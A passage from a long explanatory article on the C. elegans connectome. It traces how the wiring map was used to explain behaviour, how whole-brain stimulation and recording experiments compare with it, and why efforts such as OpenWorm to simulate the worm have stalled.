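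More seriously, the 1986 map showed none of the junctions along the body between muscle and the sublateral motor neurons, whose fibres run lengthwise under the body muscles. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, estimates that these neurons supply 41% of all input to the body muscles. In 2019 the team confirmed these junctions by sampling several worms, but still did not trace them all. The Transmitter's *new maps of neuronal connections reveal roundworms wiring* reports that the researchers called their maps a "conceptualization" because they had extrapolated in places and combined data from several animals.

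Combining several worms into one wiring diagram is harmless only if they all have the same wiring. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) tested this by mapping the nerve ring and its surroundings in eight genetically identical worms, six larvae of different ages and two adults. The brain kept its overall shape from birth to adulthood, but many chemical connections changed. The pathways from the senses and to the muscles were heavily remodelled as the worm grew, while the central decision-making circuits changed little. Individuals also differed substantially. Varshney and colleagues had estimated that more than 75% of connections recur from worm to worm, which is high for an animal but still leaves many connections that can differ.

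### Touching a worm with an eyebrow hair

A worm stroked with an eyebrow hair backs away if touched near the head and moves forward if touched near the tail. Martin Chalfie, then a young researcher in Brenner's laboratory, used White's unfinished map to explain this behavior. Some neurons just under the skin contained unusually large microtubules (hollow protein rods), which suggested that they sensed touch. When Chalfie and John Sulston killed these neurons with a laser, the worms stopped responding to the hair.

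Chalfie then followed the connections inwards from the touch neurons. Those in the tail led to interneurons that drive the motor neurons for moving forward, and those in the head led to the interneurons for moving backward. He predicted which interneurons each response needed, and Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reports that killing them with the laser confirmed his predictions. This was a good test because he made the predictions from the wiring and checked them on behaviour. The worm has 46 classes of interneurons, so someone choosing blindly would rarely have found the right cells.

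The full account, which Chalfie and colleagues published in 1985, includes 6 touch neurons, 5 pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons. These 85 neurons, more than a quarter of the nervous system, move the worm away from the touch of a hair. The signal from the tail passes through a single pair of interneurons, called PVC. The signal from the head passes through a pair called AVD, and in older worms also through a pair called AVB. One of the errors that Cook's team later found was that the left and right PVC neurons had been switched, but this doesn't affect the explanation, which treats them as a pair.

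The map could not show which motor neurons excite muscles and which inhibit them. Some of that information came from *Ascaris*, a parasite of pigs with recognisably the same kinds of motor neurons. It is a hundred times as long as *C. elegans*, so biologists had been able to record from its cells with electrodes.

Brenner's plan of comparing mutants with normal worms also worked in some cases. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-4* can move forward, but they curl up when touched on the head. White found that their motor neurons had the normal shape but the wrong inputs. On the belly side, the motor neurons for moving backward received signals from the interneurons for moving forward. This result was not published until 1992, together with the discovery that *unc-4* makes a protein that regulates other genes.

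### Predicting what PDB does

In 2017 Gang Yan, Petra Vértes and colleagues used the map to predict the role of a neuron that nobody had studied. They borrowed a question from control engineering. If an experimenter could stimulate the worm's touch neurons in any pattern, how many of its muscles could they move independently of one another? The team described the nervous system with a linear equation,

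dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x is the activity of all the neurons and muscles, A is the table of connections, u is the stimulation, and B shows which neurons receive it. If C picks out the muscles, the number that can move independently is the rank (the number of independent columns) of

[CB, CAB, CA²B, …]

Each extra A takes the signal one connection further.

Suppose a touch neuron connects to one interneuron, which connects to two muscles. Both muscles always get the same signal, apart from its size, so the rank is 1. If a second route with an extra neuron also leads to one of the muscles, the signal reaches that muscle at two different delays. The right pattern of stimulation can then move the muscles separately, so the rank is 2. Killing a neuron on the longer route brings the rank back to 1, although both muscles still receive signals.

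Yan's team deleted neurons from the map and recalculated how well the network could control the worm's muscles. Deleting any of twelve classes of neuron reduced that control. Laser experiments had already linked most of these classes to movement, but the link for PDB, a single motor neuron in the tail, was new. When the researchers killed PDB, the worms could still crawl, but they lost much of their normal preference for making their deepest bends towards the belly.

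The team also tested the six DD motor neurons, which belong to one class and look much alike. According to the calculation, killing any one of the last three would affect movement, but killing any one of the first three would not. As predicted, killing the fourth or fifth changed how the rear of the body moved, while killing the second or third did not.

The rank is the same for almost any strengths and signs of the connections, so the method works with a map that omits them. For the same reason, it cannot show how losing a neuron will change a worm's behaviour. The researchers learned about the bends by filming worms. PDB's role also looks less surprising now than it did in 2017. Cook and colleagues consider it a twelfth member of the AS class of motor neurons, which it resembles in everything except the route of its fibre, so an anatomist might have guessed that it affects movement. The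 DD result is more impressive, because class membership could not have distinguished the fourth DD neuron from the third.

### The nerve ring

Most of the worm's behaviour depends on circuits in and around the nerve ring, where the map was much less help. Emmons writes in his 2015 commentary that no clear circuits were apparent there, because the neurons are so heavily cross-connected that almost any one can reach almost any other in a few steps. In his later analysis, 13 classes of interneurons that run along the belly collectively reach, through chemical synapses, 59% of the worm's neurons in one step and 98% in two. Listing the neurons a signal could reach is therefore not much use for working out where it goes. Nearly 40 years after the map, Emmons counts 26 of the 46 interneuron classes as having largely unknown functions.

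Behaviour controlled by the nerve ring is also harder to define than a flinch. A worm looking for food turns more often when conditions worsen and less often when they improve. An observer can predict that it will end up near the food, but not when it will next turn.

Neuroscientists disagree about how useful the map has been. Anthony Movshon of New York University said in a public debate that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything", according to Scientific American. Chalfie told the magazine that it had been "absolutely critical" to his work on touch. These statements can both be true, since Chalfie also had a laser and a simple behaviour to test. But Movshon's further claim that the map had not materially improved our understanding of the worm is hard to reconcile with the touch circuit. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who has studied the worm for decades, said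 that her group consults the wiring diagrams for every experiment, as a starting point for hypotheses.

### One diagram, eight circuits

An electron micrograph doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. A circuit of three neurons is enough to show how much this matters. Suppose that neuron A connects to neuron B directly and also through a third neuron, C. Every connection has a strength of 1, with a plus sign if it excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. The net effect of A on B is the direct weight plus the product of the two indirect ones:

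net effect = w(A→B) + w(A→C) × w(C→B)

| A→B | A→C | C→B | Net effect of A on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 1 + 1 = +2 |
| + | − | − | 1 + 1 = +2 |
| + | + | − | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| + | − | + | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| − | + | + | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| − | − | − | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| − | + | − | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| − | − | + | −1 − 1 = −2 |

In the second row, A excites B both directly and by inhibiting C, which would otherwise inhibit B. All eight circuits have the same wiring diagram, but A excites B in two of them, inhibits it in two and has no effect in four. An experimenter who stimulated A and saw no response in B might conclude that the two were unconnected, even though A connects to B both directly and through C.

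The zeros in the table depend on the strengths being equal. If the two connections through C each have a strength of 0.5, the indirect route has a strength of only 0.25, and the four zeros become +0.75 or −0.75. The direct connection then always determines the direction of the effect. Anatomists estimate strength by counting the synapses between two neurons or, more recently, by adding up the number of slices each synapse spans. Bigger synapses are probably stronger on the whole, but size is only a proxy for how the receiving neuron responds.

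The diagram also omits how long each step takes, although it gives the number of steps on each route. In the third row, the direct excitation may reach B before the inhibition that comes through C. B would then be active briefly before the two cancelled out, which might be long enough to start a movement.

The formula also assumes that C's output is proportional to its input. A real neuron might respond only to strong signals. In that case, A would excite B when A was weakly active and have no effect on B when A was strongly active. Predicting this requires knowing the electrical properties of each neuron. Worm neurons are so small that researchers have only recently managed to record from them with electrodes, and doing so is still difficult.

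A worm may respond differently at different times, depending on its internal state. For example, worms learn to return to the temperature and saltiness at which they last found food. Extrasynaptic signalling can also change how a circuit behaves. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that micrographs would not show this signalling.

Some of the connections are ambiguous. Varshney and colleagues note that a synapse often faces two neurons at once, and the pictures don't show whether one or both receive the signal. The pictures also don't show whether a gap junction lets current through in only one direction.

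### Filling in the signs

Biologists have made the most progress with sign. They can identify the neurotransmitter a neuron releases by checking which genes it uses to make and package neurotransmitters. Wang, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *A neurotransmitter atlas of C. elegans males and hermaphrodites*, checked 15 genes in both sexes, using 16 worm strains in which a fluorescent protein marks the cells that use a particular gene.

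Earlier lists of the neurons that release glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA had also been considered complete. Wang and colleagues found more cells that express most of the genes they tested, including two neuron classes, DVA and PVN, that appear to use glutamate at a low level. They also found many more neurons that may release several transmitters, some that may rely entirely on neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules), and hints of unidentified transmitters.

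If A excited both its targets in the three-neuron circuit, only two of the eight versions would remain, with net effects of +2 and 0. But the sign can also depend on the target's receptors. In 2007 Sreekanth Chalasani, Bargmann and colleagues showed that the smell neuron AWC releases glutamate onto two interneurons, exciting one and inhibiting the other.

The CeNGEN consortium's atlas helps identify receptors by listing which genes each class of neuron expresses in hermaphrodites at the last larval stage. In 2020 Bánk Fenyves and colleagues combined data on transmitters and receptors to predict the signs of the worm's chemical connections, and estimated that excitatory connections outnumber inhibitory ones by about four to one. Some receiving neurons express genes for both excitatory and inhibitory receptors, which leaves the sign in doubt. Wang and colleagues also caution that a cell may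 copy a gene into RNA without making the protein. Gene activity can suggest a connection's sign, but researchers have to stimulate one neuron in a living worm and record from another to check it and to measure how strong the effect is and how long it takes.

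## Measured signals in living worms against the wiring diagram

In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues introduced worms whose neurons glow in different colours, so that researchers could identify each neuron in whole-brain recordings. They made one of the first comparisons between such recordings and the connectome, and found no correlation. A separate team got the same result a year later. Yemini told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that some neuroscientists could not believe his team's finding, while others saw a natural difference between hardware and software.

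Recordings of this kind show only which neurons are active together. Two neurons may be active together because a third drives both, and an observer learns nothing about the connections of a neuron that stays silent. Stimulating one neuron and watching the others avoids both problems. Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton did this for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*).

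### One neuron at a time

The team bred worms in which every neuron carried proteins that activate it under purple light, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside it (a sign of activity), and Yemini's colour labels. They held each worm still with a drug and tiny plastic beads, but it stayed awake and its throat kept pumping.

Every 30 seconds, a computer selected a neuron, mostly at random, and aimed a roughly neuron-sized laser spot at it for up to half a second. Meanwhile, a microscope imaged the head in three dimensions twice per second. The researchers set the stimulus so that a neuron responded about as strongly as it would to a smell.

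They recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, which allowed at most 80 stimulations per worm. But each stimulation tests one neuron's effect on every other neuron in view, so they measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. They observed some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

Worm neurons are sometimes active for no obvious reason, so a neuron that becomes active after another is stimulated isn't necessarily responding to it. Randi and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's activity with recordings made without stimulation. They called a pair "functionally connected" only if the difference was large and consistent enough that about 5% of the accepted pairs would be false positives. By this standard, 1,310 pairs (6%) were functionally connected.

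Many of the other 94% of pairs met neither the test for a connection nor the test for non-connection, often because the second neuron responded on some occasions and not on others. The researchers called a pair "functionally non-connected" only when they had positive evidence that the second neuron behaved much as it did without stimulation.

### Where the wiring was right

A functional connection includes every route by which a signal can travel, so two neurons can have one without sharing a synapse. Directly wired pairs were still the most likely to be functionally connected, and the chance fell with each extra step between the two neurons. Functionally connected pairs were 2.1 steps apart on average. Left and right members of the same class, which often share gap junctions, were eight times as likely to be functionally connected as random pairs.

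Some individual predictions also held up. The neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons, but its target OLLR has an inhibitory acetylcholine receptor. Geneticists had therefore predicted inhibition, and stimulating SAADL did inhibit OLLR. Overall, 11% of functional connections were inhibitory, whereas about 20% of synapses had been predicted to be inhibitory from gene activity. The measured figure is probably too low, because calcium imaging can reveal inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

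A prediction based on gene activity was wrong for another pair of neurons. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD and its partner AIY have the molecules needed for AFD to inhibit AIY with glutamate, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide.

### A prediction from anatomy

Many pairs of neurons with a direct wired connection were functionally non-connected. This alone doesn't show that the wiring diagram failed, because the researchers counted two neurons as wired if even one synapse joined them in any one of four mapped worms, and because an excitatory route can cancel an inhibitory one. To test the diagram fairly, Randi and colleagues needed to predict the total effect along all routes, so they simulated the experiment on a computer.

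They built a connectome-constrained model from these ingredients:

- **Strengths:** average synapse counts from four mapped worms, three adults and one larva.
- **Signs:** the predictions that Fenyves and colleagues had made from gene activity. Where these were ambiguous, the model treated the connection as excitatory.
- **Electrical properties and timing:** values that earlier modellers of the worm had commonly used.

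They then injected a current into one simulated neuron, used the equations for synapses and gap junctions to calculate how the signal spread, and recorded the peak voltage change in every other neuron. Repeating this for every neuron gave a predicted response for every pair.

Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one, with a P value of 10⁻⁸⁸. So small a P value means that the tendency is almost certainly real, but with thousands of pairs even a weak tendency can produce one. To judge how well the predictions matched the sizes of the responses, the researchers used R²:

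R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average response for every pair scores 0, and a prediction worse than this guess scores below 0.

The model works in volts and the microscope measures brightness, so the researchers multiplied all the predictions by the single number that gave the best fit. This scaling can't change a prediction of zero. Suppose the model predicts responses of 0, 1 and 2 for three pairs, and the measured responses are 3, 1 and 2. The best multiplier is 1, which leaves an error only on the first pair, and its square is 9. Guessing the average measured response, 2, for all three pairs gives errors of 1, −1 and 0, whose squares add up to 2. R² is therefore 1 − 9/2 = −3.5, although two of the three predictions are exactly right.

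The real R² was also below zero, meaning that the anatomy with these assumed parameters predicted response sizes less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have. The team found large responses in pairs for which the model had predicted almost none.

Because the assumed connection strengths and signs were an obvious possible cause of the mismatch, Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, under some simplifying assumptions and allowing only connections in the connectome. Agreement improved but remained poor, so they looked for signals that travel outside those connections.

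### Signals that micrographs cannot show

Neurons pack neuropeptides into dense-core vesicles, small sacs that have dark centres in electron micrographs. A neuron can release the neuropeptides away from any synapse, and any neuron with a matching receptor can respond. The micrographs show the vesicles but not which neurons can respond, because the receptors are far too small to see in them.

In 2023 Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues mapped this extrasynaptic signalling from molecular data instead. They combined the CeNGEN atlas with tests of which neuropeptides activate which receptors. If one neuron makes a neuropeptide and another makes its receptor, the first may be able to signal to the second. The network is dense, and The Transmitter reports that neurons have more neuropeptide connections than synaptic ones on average. Like a synapse in a micrograph, a connection in this network doesn't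 show that a signal will get through.

Randi and colleagues tested whether such signals matter by repeating their experiment in 18 worms without a working *unc-31* gene. These mutants have trouble releasing the contents of dense-core vesicles, but the gene isn't needed for ordinary release at synapses. Many functional connections survived, and the measured responses matched the anatomical predictions better than in normal worms, though still poorly. A smaller share of neuron pairs was functionally connected, but with 18 worms instead of 113, the researchers would have missed more connections anyway.

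The neuron RID is the best example, because it has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers stimulated it, the neurons URX, ADL and AWB responded strongly, although the anatomical model had predicted no response. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons have two or three steps, and each route depends on a single synapse found in only one of the four mapped worms. All three neurons have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

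The team then searched all their data and found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally non-connected in the mutants. One pair runs from M3L to URYVL, which have no direct connection. Another links the left and right AVD neurons, which have at most a faint gap junction between them. The delays in these pairs were similar to those in other functional connections, and some extrasynaptic signals took less than a second. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slowly changing how excitable a neuron is, rather than carrying messages from one neuron to another.

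In most of the 53 pairs, the first neuron makes a neuropeptide that fits a receptor on the second. This is weak evidence by itself, because in such a dense network many random pairs would match too. The loss of the response in mutants is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a direct extrasynaptic link existed. The mutation removes this signalling from the whole worm, so it may have made some neuron along a wired route less excitable. The figure of 53 is probably an undercount of the pairs that communicate outside synapses, because the search missed pairs that also communicate through wired connections and any whose responses were too irregular to pass the tests.

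### How far to trust the atlas

Randi and colleagues acknowledge that their worms were not normal. The added genes slowed their free crawling speed to 0.02 or 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their neurons may also signal differently. Holding a worm still also affects its brain activity. In *Reading the mind of the worm*, Scholz, Linder and colleagues found large differences across the brain between recordings of the same animal moving freely and unable to move.

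Because the statistics were conservative, 1,310 is a minimum. If the values borrowed from earlier models were wrong, the anatomical prediction would have failed even with a perfect wiring diagram. *Connectomes*, a review of how neuroscientists use wiring diagrams, describes this kind of simulation as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, not of the living brain. RID is a stronger case against relying on anatomy alone because it does not depend on those assumed values.

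The atlas helped predict which neurons tend to be active together. The researchers measured this pattern in the spontaneous activity of immobilised worms without the light-activated proteins. Synapse counts predicted it poorly, the anatomical model did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the atlas's measured responses did best. The improvement was largest when the researchers drove the simulation through six neurons chosen because they gave the best match, so part of its advantage may come from that choice. The simulation uses only measured signals, so its success is little evidence of what can be predicted from the wiring diagram.

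### Fitting the wires to the recordings

In November 2024 Leifer's laboratory posted a study that seemed to point the other way. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, trained a much simpler model on part of the atlas data. Their equation has the same general form as the one Yan's team used to predict the role of PDB, with random noise added:

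x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise

As before, x is the neurons' activity and Bu is the stimulation. Each entry in the table A gives the effect of one neuron on another at the next moment. If the connectome has no connection between two neurons, their entry must be zero. Otherwise, the fit can give it any value, positive or negative.

Signals can still reach neurons that have no direct connection to the stimulated neuron. Suppose neuron 1 connects only to neuron 2, with a weight of 0.5, and neuron 2 connects to neuron 3, with a weight of 0.4. If a stimulus sets the activity of neuron 1 to 1, neuron 2 reaches 0.5 at the next step and neuron 3 reaches 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 one step later. An experimenter would see neuron 3 respond to neuron 1 although no synapse joins them. The model explains many of the responses between unconnected neurons in this way, without extrasynaptic signalling.

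Creamer and colleagues stimulated each neuron in the fitted model and compared the results with measurements from worms not used to fit it. The model's predictions correlated with those measurements 92% as strongly as measurements from different groups of worms correlated with each other. For example, if the average responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.50, a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the second group would score 92%. The model therefore predicts responses in new worms almost as well as measurements from other worms do. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the model explains 92% of what a neuron does. If worms vary a lot, both predictions can be poor for any one worm.

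To test whether the wiring itself was responsible, the researchers also shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of allowed connections the same, and fitted the model again. It did much worse. This is the best evidence so far that the connectome helps to predict activity across the worm's brain. Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions, and The Transmitter reports that a model with no connectome constraint performed poorly. Removing a constraint can worsen a model's predictions for new worms because the model can then fit the peculiarities of the worms it was trained on.

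### Why the two results are compatible

The 2023 paper also fitted the strengths and signs of the wired connections, but agreement remained poor. However, the two studies differ in more than one way.

| | Randi and colleagues, anatomical model | Randi and colleagues, fitted version | Creamer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths and signs | synapse counts and gene activity | fitted to measured responses | fitted to recordings |
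| Other assumptions | electrical properties from earlier models | further simplifying assumptions | linear effects plus random noise |
| Yardstick | R², where 1 is a perfect match | R², where 1 is a perfect match | how well responses reproduce |
| Result | below zero | better, but still poor | 92% in held-out worms |

The choice of measure makes a large difference. R² counts every gap between prediction and measurement as model error, including gaps caused by chance variation between worms. A perfect model of the average worm would therefore have scored less than 1, perhaps much less, because the researchers had observed some pairs only once. Creamer and colleagues allowed for this variation by comparing their model with the reproducibility of the data.

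Variation alone doesn't explain a negative R², because a model with the right average responses should still beat guessing the same value for every pair. The strengths, signs or electrical properties in the anatomical model must have been badly wrong. A connectome can contain useful information about which signals are possible and still give bad predictions when researchers guess the missing values. It is harder to say why the 2023 fitted version did so much worse than the later model, because the equations, the fitting and the measure of performance all changed.

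The 92% is some evidence that extrasynaptic signalling matters little, and Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", but a good fit doesn't prove that each signal took the route the model gives it. RID probably acts on URX through neuropeptides, and a fitting procedure could reproduce the effect by strengthening a weak two-step route between them. The shuffled connectomes only partly address this problem, because they test the wiring as a whole and not individual routes.

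Matthew Creamer accepts that extrasynaptic signals "may be very important" for particular connections, and he thinks differences between animals could lead researchers to underestimate these signals. Hannes Buelow of Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the model doesn't show where its causal relationships come from. He suggested testing it on the sensory circuits, where biologists already know many of the pathways. That would be a good next step, because many different sets of weights could produce the right overall responses.

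### Hubs and modules

Leifer had hoped that the wiring and the signals would at least have the same broad organisation. In a 2025 *PRX Life* paper, Sophie Dvali and colleagues compared the two as networks. According to the group's conference abstract, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, they built one network from the connectome's chemical synapses and gap junctions and the other from the measured signals.

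Modules are groups of neurons with more links to one another than to the rest of the network. Across most of the brain, the modules in the wiring diagram did not match those in the network of measured signals. The exception was the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, whose neurons form a separate module in both. The two networks also had mostly different "rich clubs", the neurons with an especially large number of links. The AVE pair of neurons, which helps the worm move backward, was unusual in having many links in both networks.

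This result can be reconciled with Creamer's model, which predicts signals well from the wiring. The model keeps every connection and gives each a weight, while a module or a list of hubs summarizes the connections and ignores their signs and strengths. A neuron with forty outgoing synapses can have little effect if its excitatory and inhibitory routes cancel, or if it is active only in certain conditions, as Dvali suggested. Network diagrams of the connectome may therefore be a poor guide to where information flows, even though the full list of connections is useful for predicting it.

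Some summaries of the connectome do relate to measured activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites imaging work in which hub neurons and indirect connections were strongly associated with overall patterns of shared activity, and inhibiting several hubs together disrupted those patterns. This does not directly contradict Dvali's result, which concerns which neurons drive which rather than which are active together.

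In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from activity to wiring. They trained a statistical model on 21 recordings, without giving it a connectome, and estimated how each neuron's activity influenced the others a fraction of a second later or after longer delays. The inferred connections matched the anatomical ones better than those from existing methods did. Ordinary activity therefore contains some information about the wiring, even if Yemini's simple comparison could not detect it.

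### From activity to movement

Other groups predict movement from recorded activity without using the wiring diagram. In *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons throughout the brain while worms crawled freely, and modelled how each neuron's activity relates to the worm's behaviour. For some neurons, this relationship changed when the worm's state changed, so the same activity could accompany different behaviour at different times.

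Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, built a model that connects the activity of just 12 neurons to the shape of the moving worm. They described the worm by the angle of its body at each point from head to tail, and wrote this as a sum of fixed curves:

angle(s, t) = a₀(t)P₀(s) + a₁(t)P₁(s) + a₂(t)P₂(s) + …

Here s is the position along the body, t is time, and each P is a standard curve called a Legendre polynomial. The first coefficient, a₀, gives the direction the worm is facing. The second, a₁, gives its overall bend, so it jumps during a sharp turn. Later coefficients describe the waves that pass along the body as it crawls. A few numbers that change over time can therefore represent the worm's posture throughout a film.

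The model has four states: moving forward, reversing, turning towards the belly and turning towards the back. Each state has its own rules for how the worm's shape changes, plus some randomness. For each state, Cohen and Dunkel also tabulated how often each of the 12 neurons was at each level of activity. The model uses these tables to infer from the neurons' activity which state the worm is probably in, and then generates the matching movement.

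The researchers report that their model accurately describes the recorded movements. They also used it to calculate which neurons to activate, and when, to steer a worm along a chosen path. They propose these calculations for future experiments that would activate the neurons with light. Steering a real worm would be a much harder test of the model than reproducing recordings.

Identifying what a worm is doing now is easier than forecasting what it will do next. In this model, the worm switches between states at random, at rates estimated from the data. If it leaves forward motion at a rate of q per second, the chance that it is still on the same forward run after t seconds is e^(−qt). If q is 0.1, a run lasts ten seconds on average, and the chance that it is still going is 82% after two seconds, 37% after ten and 0.2% after a minute. Knowing that the worm is moving forward now would help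 predict what it does over the next second or two, but hardly at all over the next minute.

Some of that randomness may only reflect what the modellers didn't measure. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that control forward and backward movement, and its results suggest that many apparently random reversals are responses to inputs from a large number of sensory neurons and interneurons. A forecaster who knew all those inputs might do much better, but would also have to predict what the worm will smell and touch as it moves.

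A worm's responses also change over time. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that a worm can learn within a one-minute trial, so a map of signals averaged over many trials can't explain how its behaviour changes over seconds to minutes. Hunger or arousal may also alter which signals get through, and Leifer's laboratory hopes to measure this by putting worms into such a state before stimulating their neurons. More recordings would also help. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay by Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording in The Transmitter, argues that the available datasets are too small to model the whole worm and come from different animals.

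Researchers now have models that can predict how neurons across an immobilised worm's head will respond on average in the seconds after someone stimulates one of them. None of these models can forecast the turns a freely crawling worm will make over the next ten minutes.

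## Attempts to simulate the worm

The models that best predict the worm's neural activity have no body, and Cohen and Dunkel's model of its movement uses recorded neural activity. Since the late 1990s, several groups have tried to build the whole animal in a computer, with simulated neurons driving simulated muscles. These modellers lacked measurements and filled the gaps with guesses or tuning. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that ordinary home computers can easily run a simulation of this size, so computing power has not been the main obstacle.

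### The first plans

The NemaSys project began at the University of Oregon around 1997. Its founders planned to model the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. According to a history of the field by OpenWorm, a later project, they published four papers on parts of the model but never finished it. In *Past and Recent Endeavours to Simulate Caenorhabditis elegans*, Petrushin, Ferrara and Blau (2015) credit the project with finding simple rules for how real worms detect whether a nearby chemical is getting stronger or weaker. The team also tried a version of these rules in a robot that steered by light.

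In 1998 researchers from Sony, Keio University and the University of Maryland announced the Perfect C. elegans Project, which they intended eventually to model every cell and its genes. *The perfect C. elegans project* (1998) argued that biologists had collected so much data on the worm that "the time is ripe" for synthetic models. The group wrote a program that displayed the embryo's cells dividing and pushing against one another, but published only one report on the project.

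The Virtual C. elegans project, at Hiroshima and Osaka universities, got further. By 2005 its simulated worm backed away from a poke on the head. The researchers took the connections from the wiring diagram, but nobody had measured their strengths, so they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many random sets of strengths, keeps those that give the best behaviour, mixes and alters them, and repeats. The simulated worm backed away because the researchers had selected strengths that made it do so. Chalfie's account of the same response was better supported because he had tested its predictions on living worms.

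### OpenWorm and Nemaload

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010: "simulate the whole C. elegans brain". A year later he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, helped start a volunteer project whose eventual aim was to model all 959 cells of the worm's body. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe a modular design, so that others could replace any part when better data arrived.

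The OpenWorm volunteers took the worm's anatomy and neural connections from published maps. They had electrode recordings of only a few types of ion channel, the pores that carry current into and out of a neuron, and inferred how the rest behave from similar channels in other species. The simulated neurons drove a soft body that could crawl through liquid or gel. In the version published in 2018, the body sent no signals back to the neurons, so the simulated worm couldn't sense its own movement or find food.

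Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal. The project was still releasing new cell and channel models in 2024, but according to a 2025 Asterisk essay on worm simulation, it has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, for lack of data.

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, another of OpenWorm's founders, ran the wiring diagram on a robot, and some readers concluded that he had uploaded a worm's brain. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger following these projects, objected in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. As far as Kaufman could tell, Busbice had simply set every connection to +1 or −1.

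David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought that OpenWorm had the wrong kind of data, because anatomists get their maps from dead worms. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram from which someone has erased every component and left only the wires. His own project, Nemaload, was to have four stages:

1. Breed worms whose neurons light up when active and respond to light.
2. Record the neurons while the worms move freely.
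3. Stimulate neurons one at a time and measure the effects.
4. Build a model from the results.

In 2011 he gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by 2020, according to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 review on the forum LessWrong. But he abandoned Nemaload in 2012 or 2013 (accounts differ), and later wrote that he would not have had to cancel it if he had started with $1 million. His diagnosis was much more accurate than his forecasts. Leifer's laboratory eventually did a large part of the third stage, in immobilised worms, and its data made Creamer's model possible.

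### Nearly 20,000 unknown numbers

To simulate a neuron in detail, modellers usually start from an equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out for the nerves of squid:

C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖpₖ(V − Eₖ)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the charge needed to change that voltage by one unit, and I is the current arriving from other neurons and the senses. The sum runs over the types of ion channel. For each type, gₖ is how easily current flows when all the channels are open, pₖ is the fraction open at a given moment, and Eₖ is the voltage at which the flow stops.

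Suppose a modeller includes 14 types of channel and already knows how each type opens and closes. Every neuron still needs 14 values of g, a value of C and at least one number for the current that leaks through the membrane, which makes at least 16 numbers per neuron, or 4,832 for the whole worm. Each chemical connection also needs a strength (positive or negative), a delay, a rise time and a decay time. Petrushin and colleagues mention a model of the motor circuits with 3,680 connection strengths, and four numbers for each of those connections would add another 14,720.

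A simulation of the worm's nervous system needs nearly 20,000 parameters, not counting those for gap junctions, neuropeptides or learning. Biologists have measured very few of them, because the standard method requires placing an electrode on each neuron, which according to Asterisk is practical for only about three neurons at once. Modellers often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that similar neurons have the same values, but this assumption is itself a guess.

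A steady crawl provides very little data for determining all these unknowns. The height, length and frequency of the wave that passes along the body describe the crawl fairly well. If a modeller can adjust thousands of parameters to match those three numbers, a huge variety of settings will work.

A chain of three cells shows the problem. Suppose a touch neuron acts on an interneuron with strength a, the interneuron acts on a muscle with strength b, and the muscle's response to touch is a × b. If the measured response is 0.2, the strengths could be 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 2, or −0.5 and −0.4. All three simulated worms respond correctly to touch. But if an experimenter stimulates the interneuron directly, the muscle's response will be 0.4 in the first worm, 2 in the second and −0.4 in the third. Modellers who fit only the response to touch can't tell which strengths are right, and may be badly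 wrong about any experiment that bypasses the touch neuron.

Models built on different mechanisms can reproduce the worm's crawling. In some that Petrushin and colleagues reviewed, a rhythm-generating circuit produces the wave of bending, while in others the wave arises because the neurons sense the bending of the body. The reviewers concluded in 2015 that biologists still lacked some of the electrical and chemical data needed to decide between the two. Better hardware would not have removed the need for these data. Si elegans, a European project that began in 2013, planned to give each of the worm's 302 neurons its own reprogrammable chip, but each chip would still have needed a correct model of its neuron.

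### BAAIWorm

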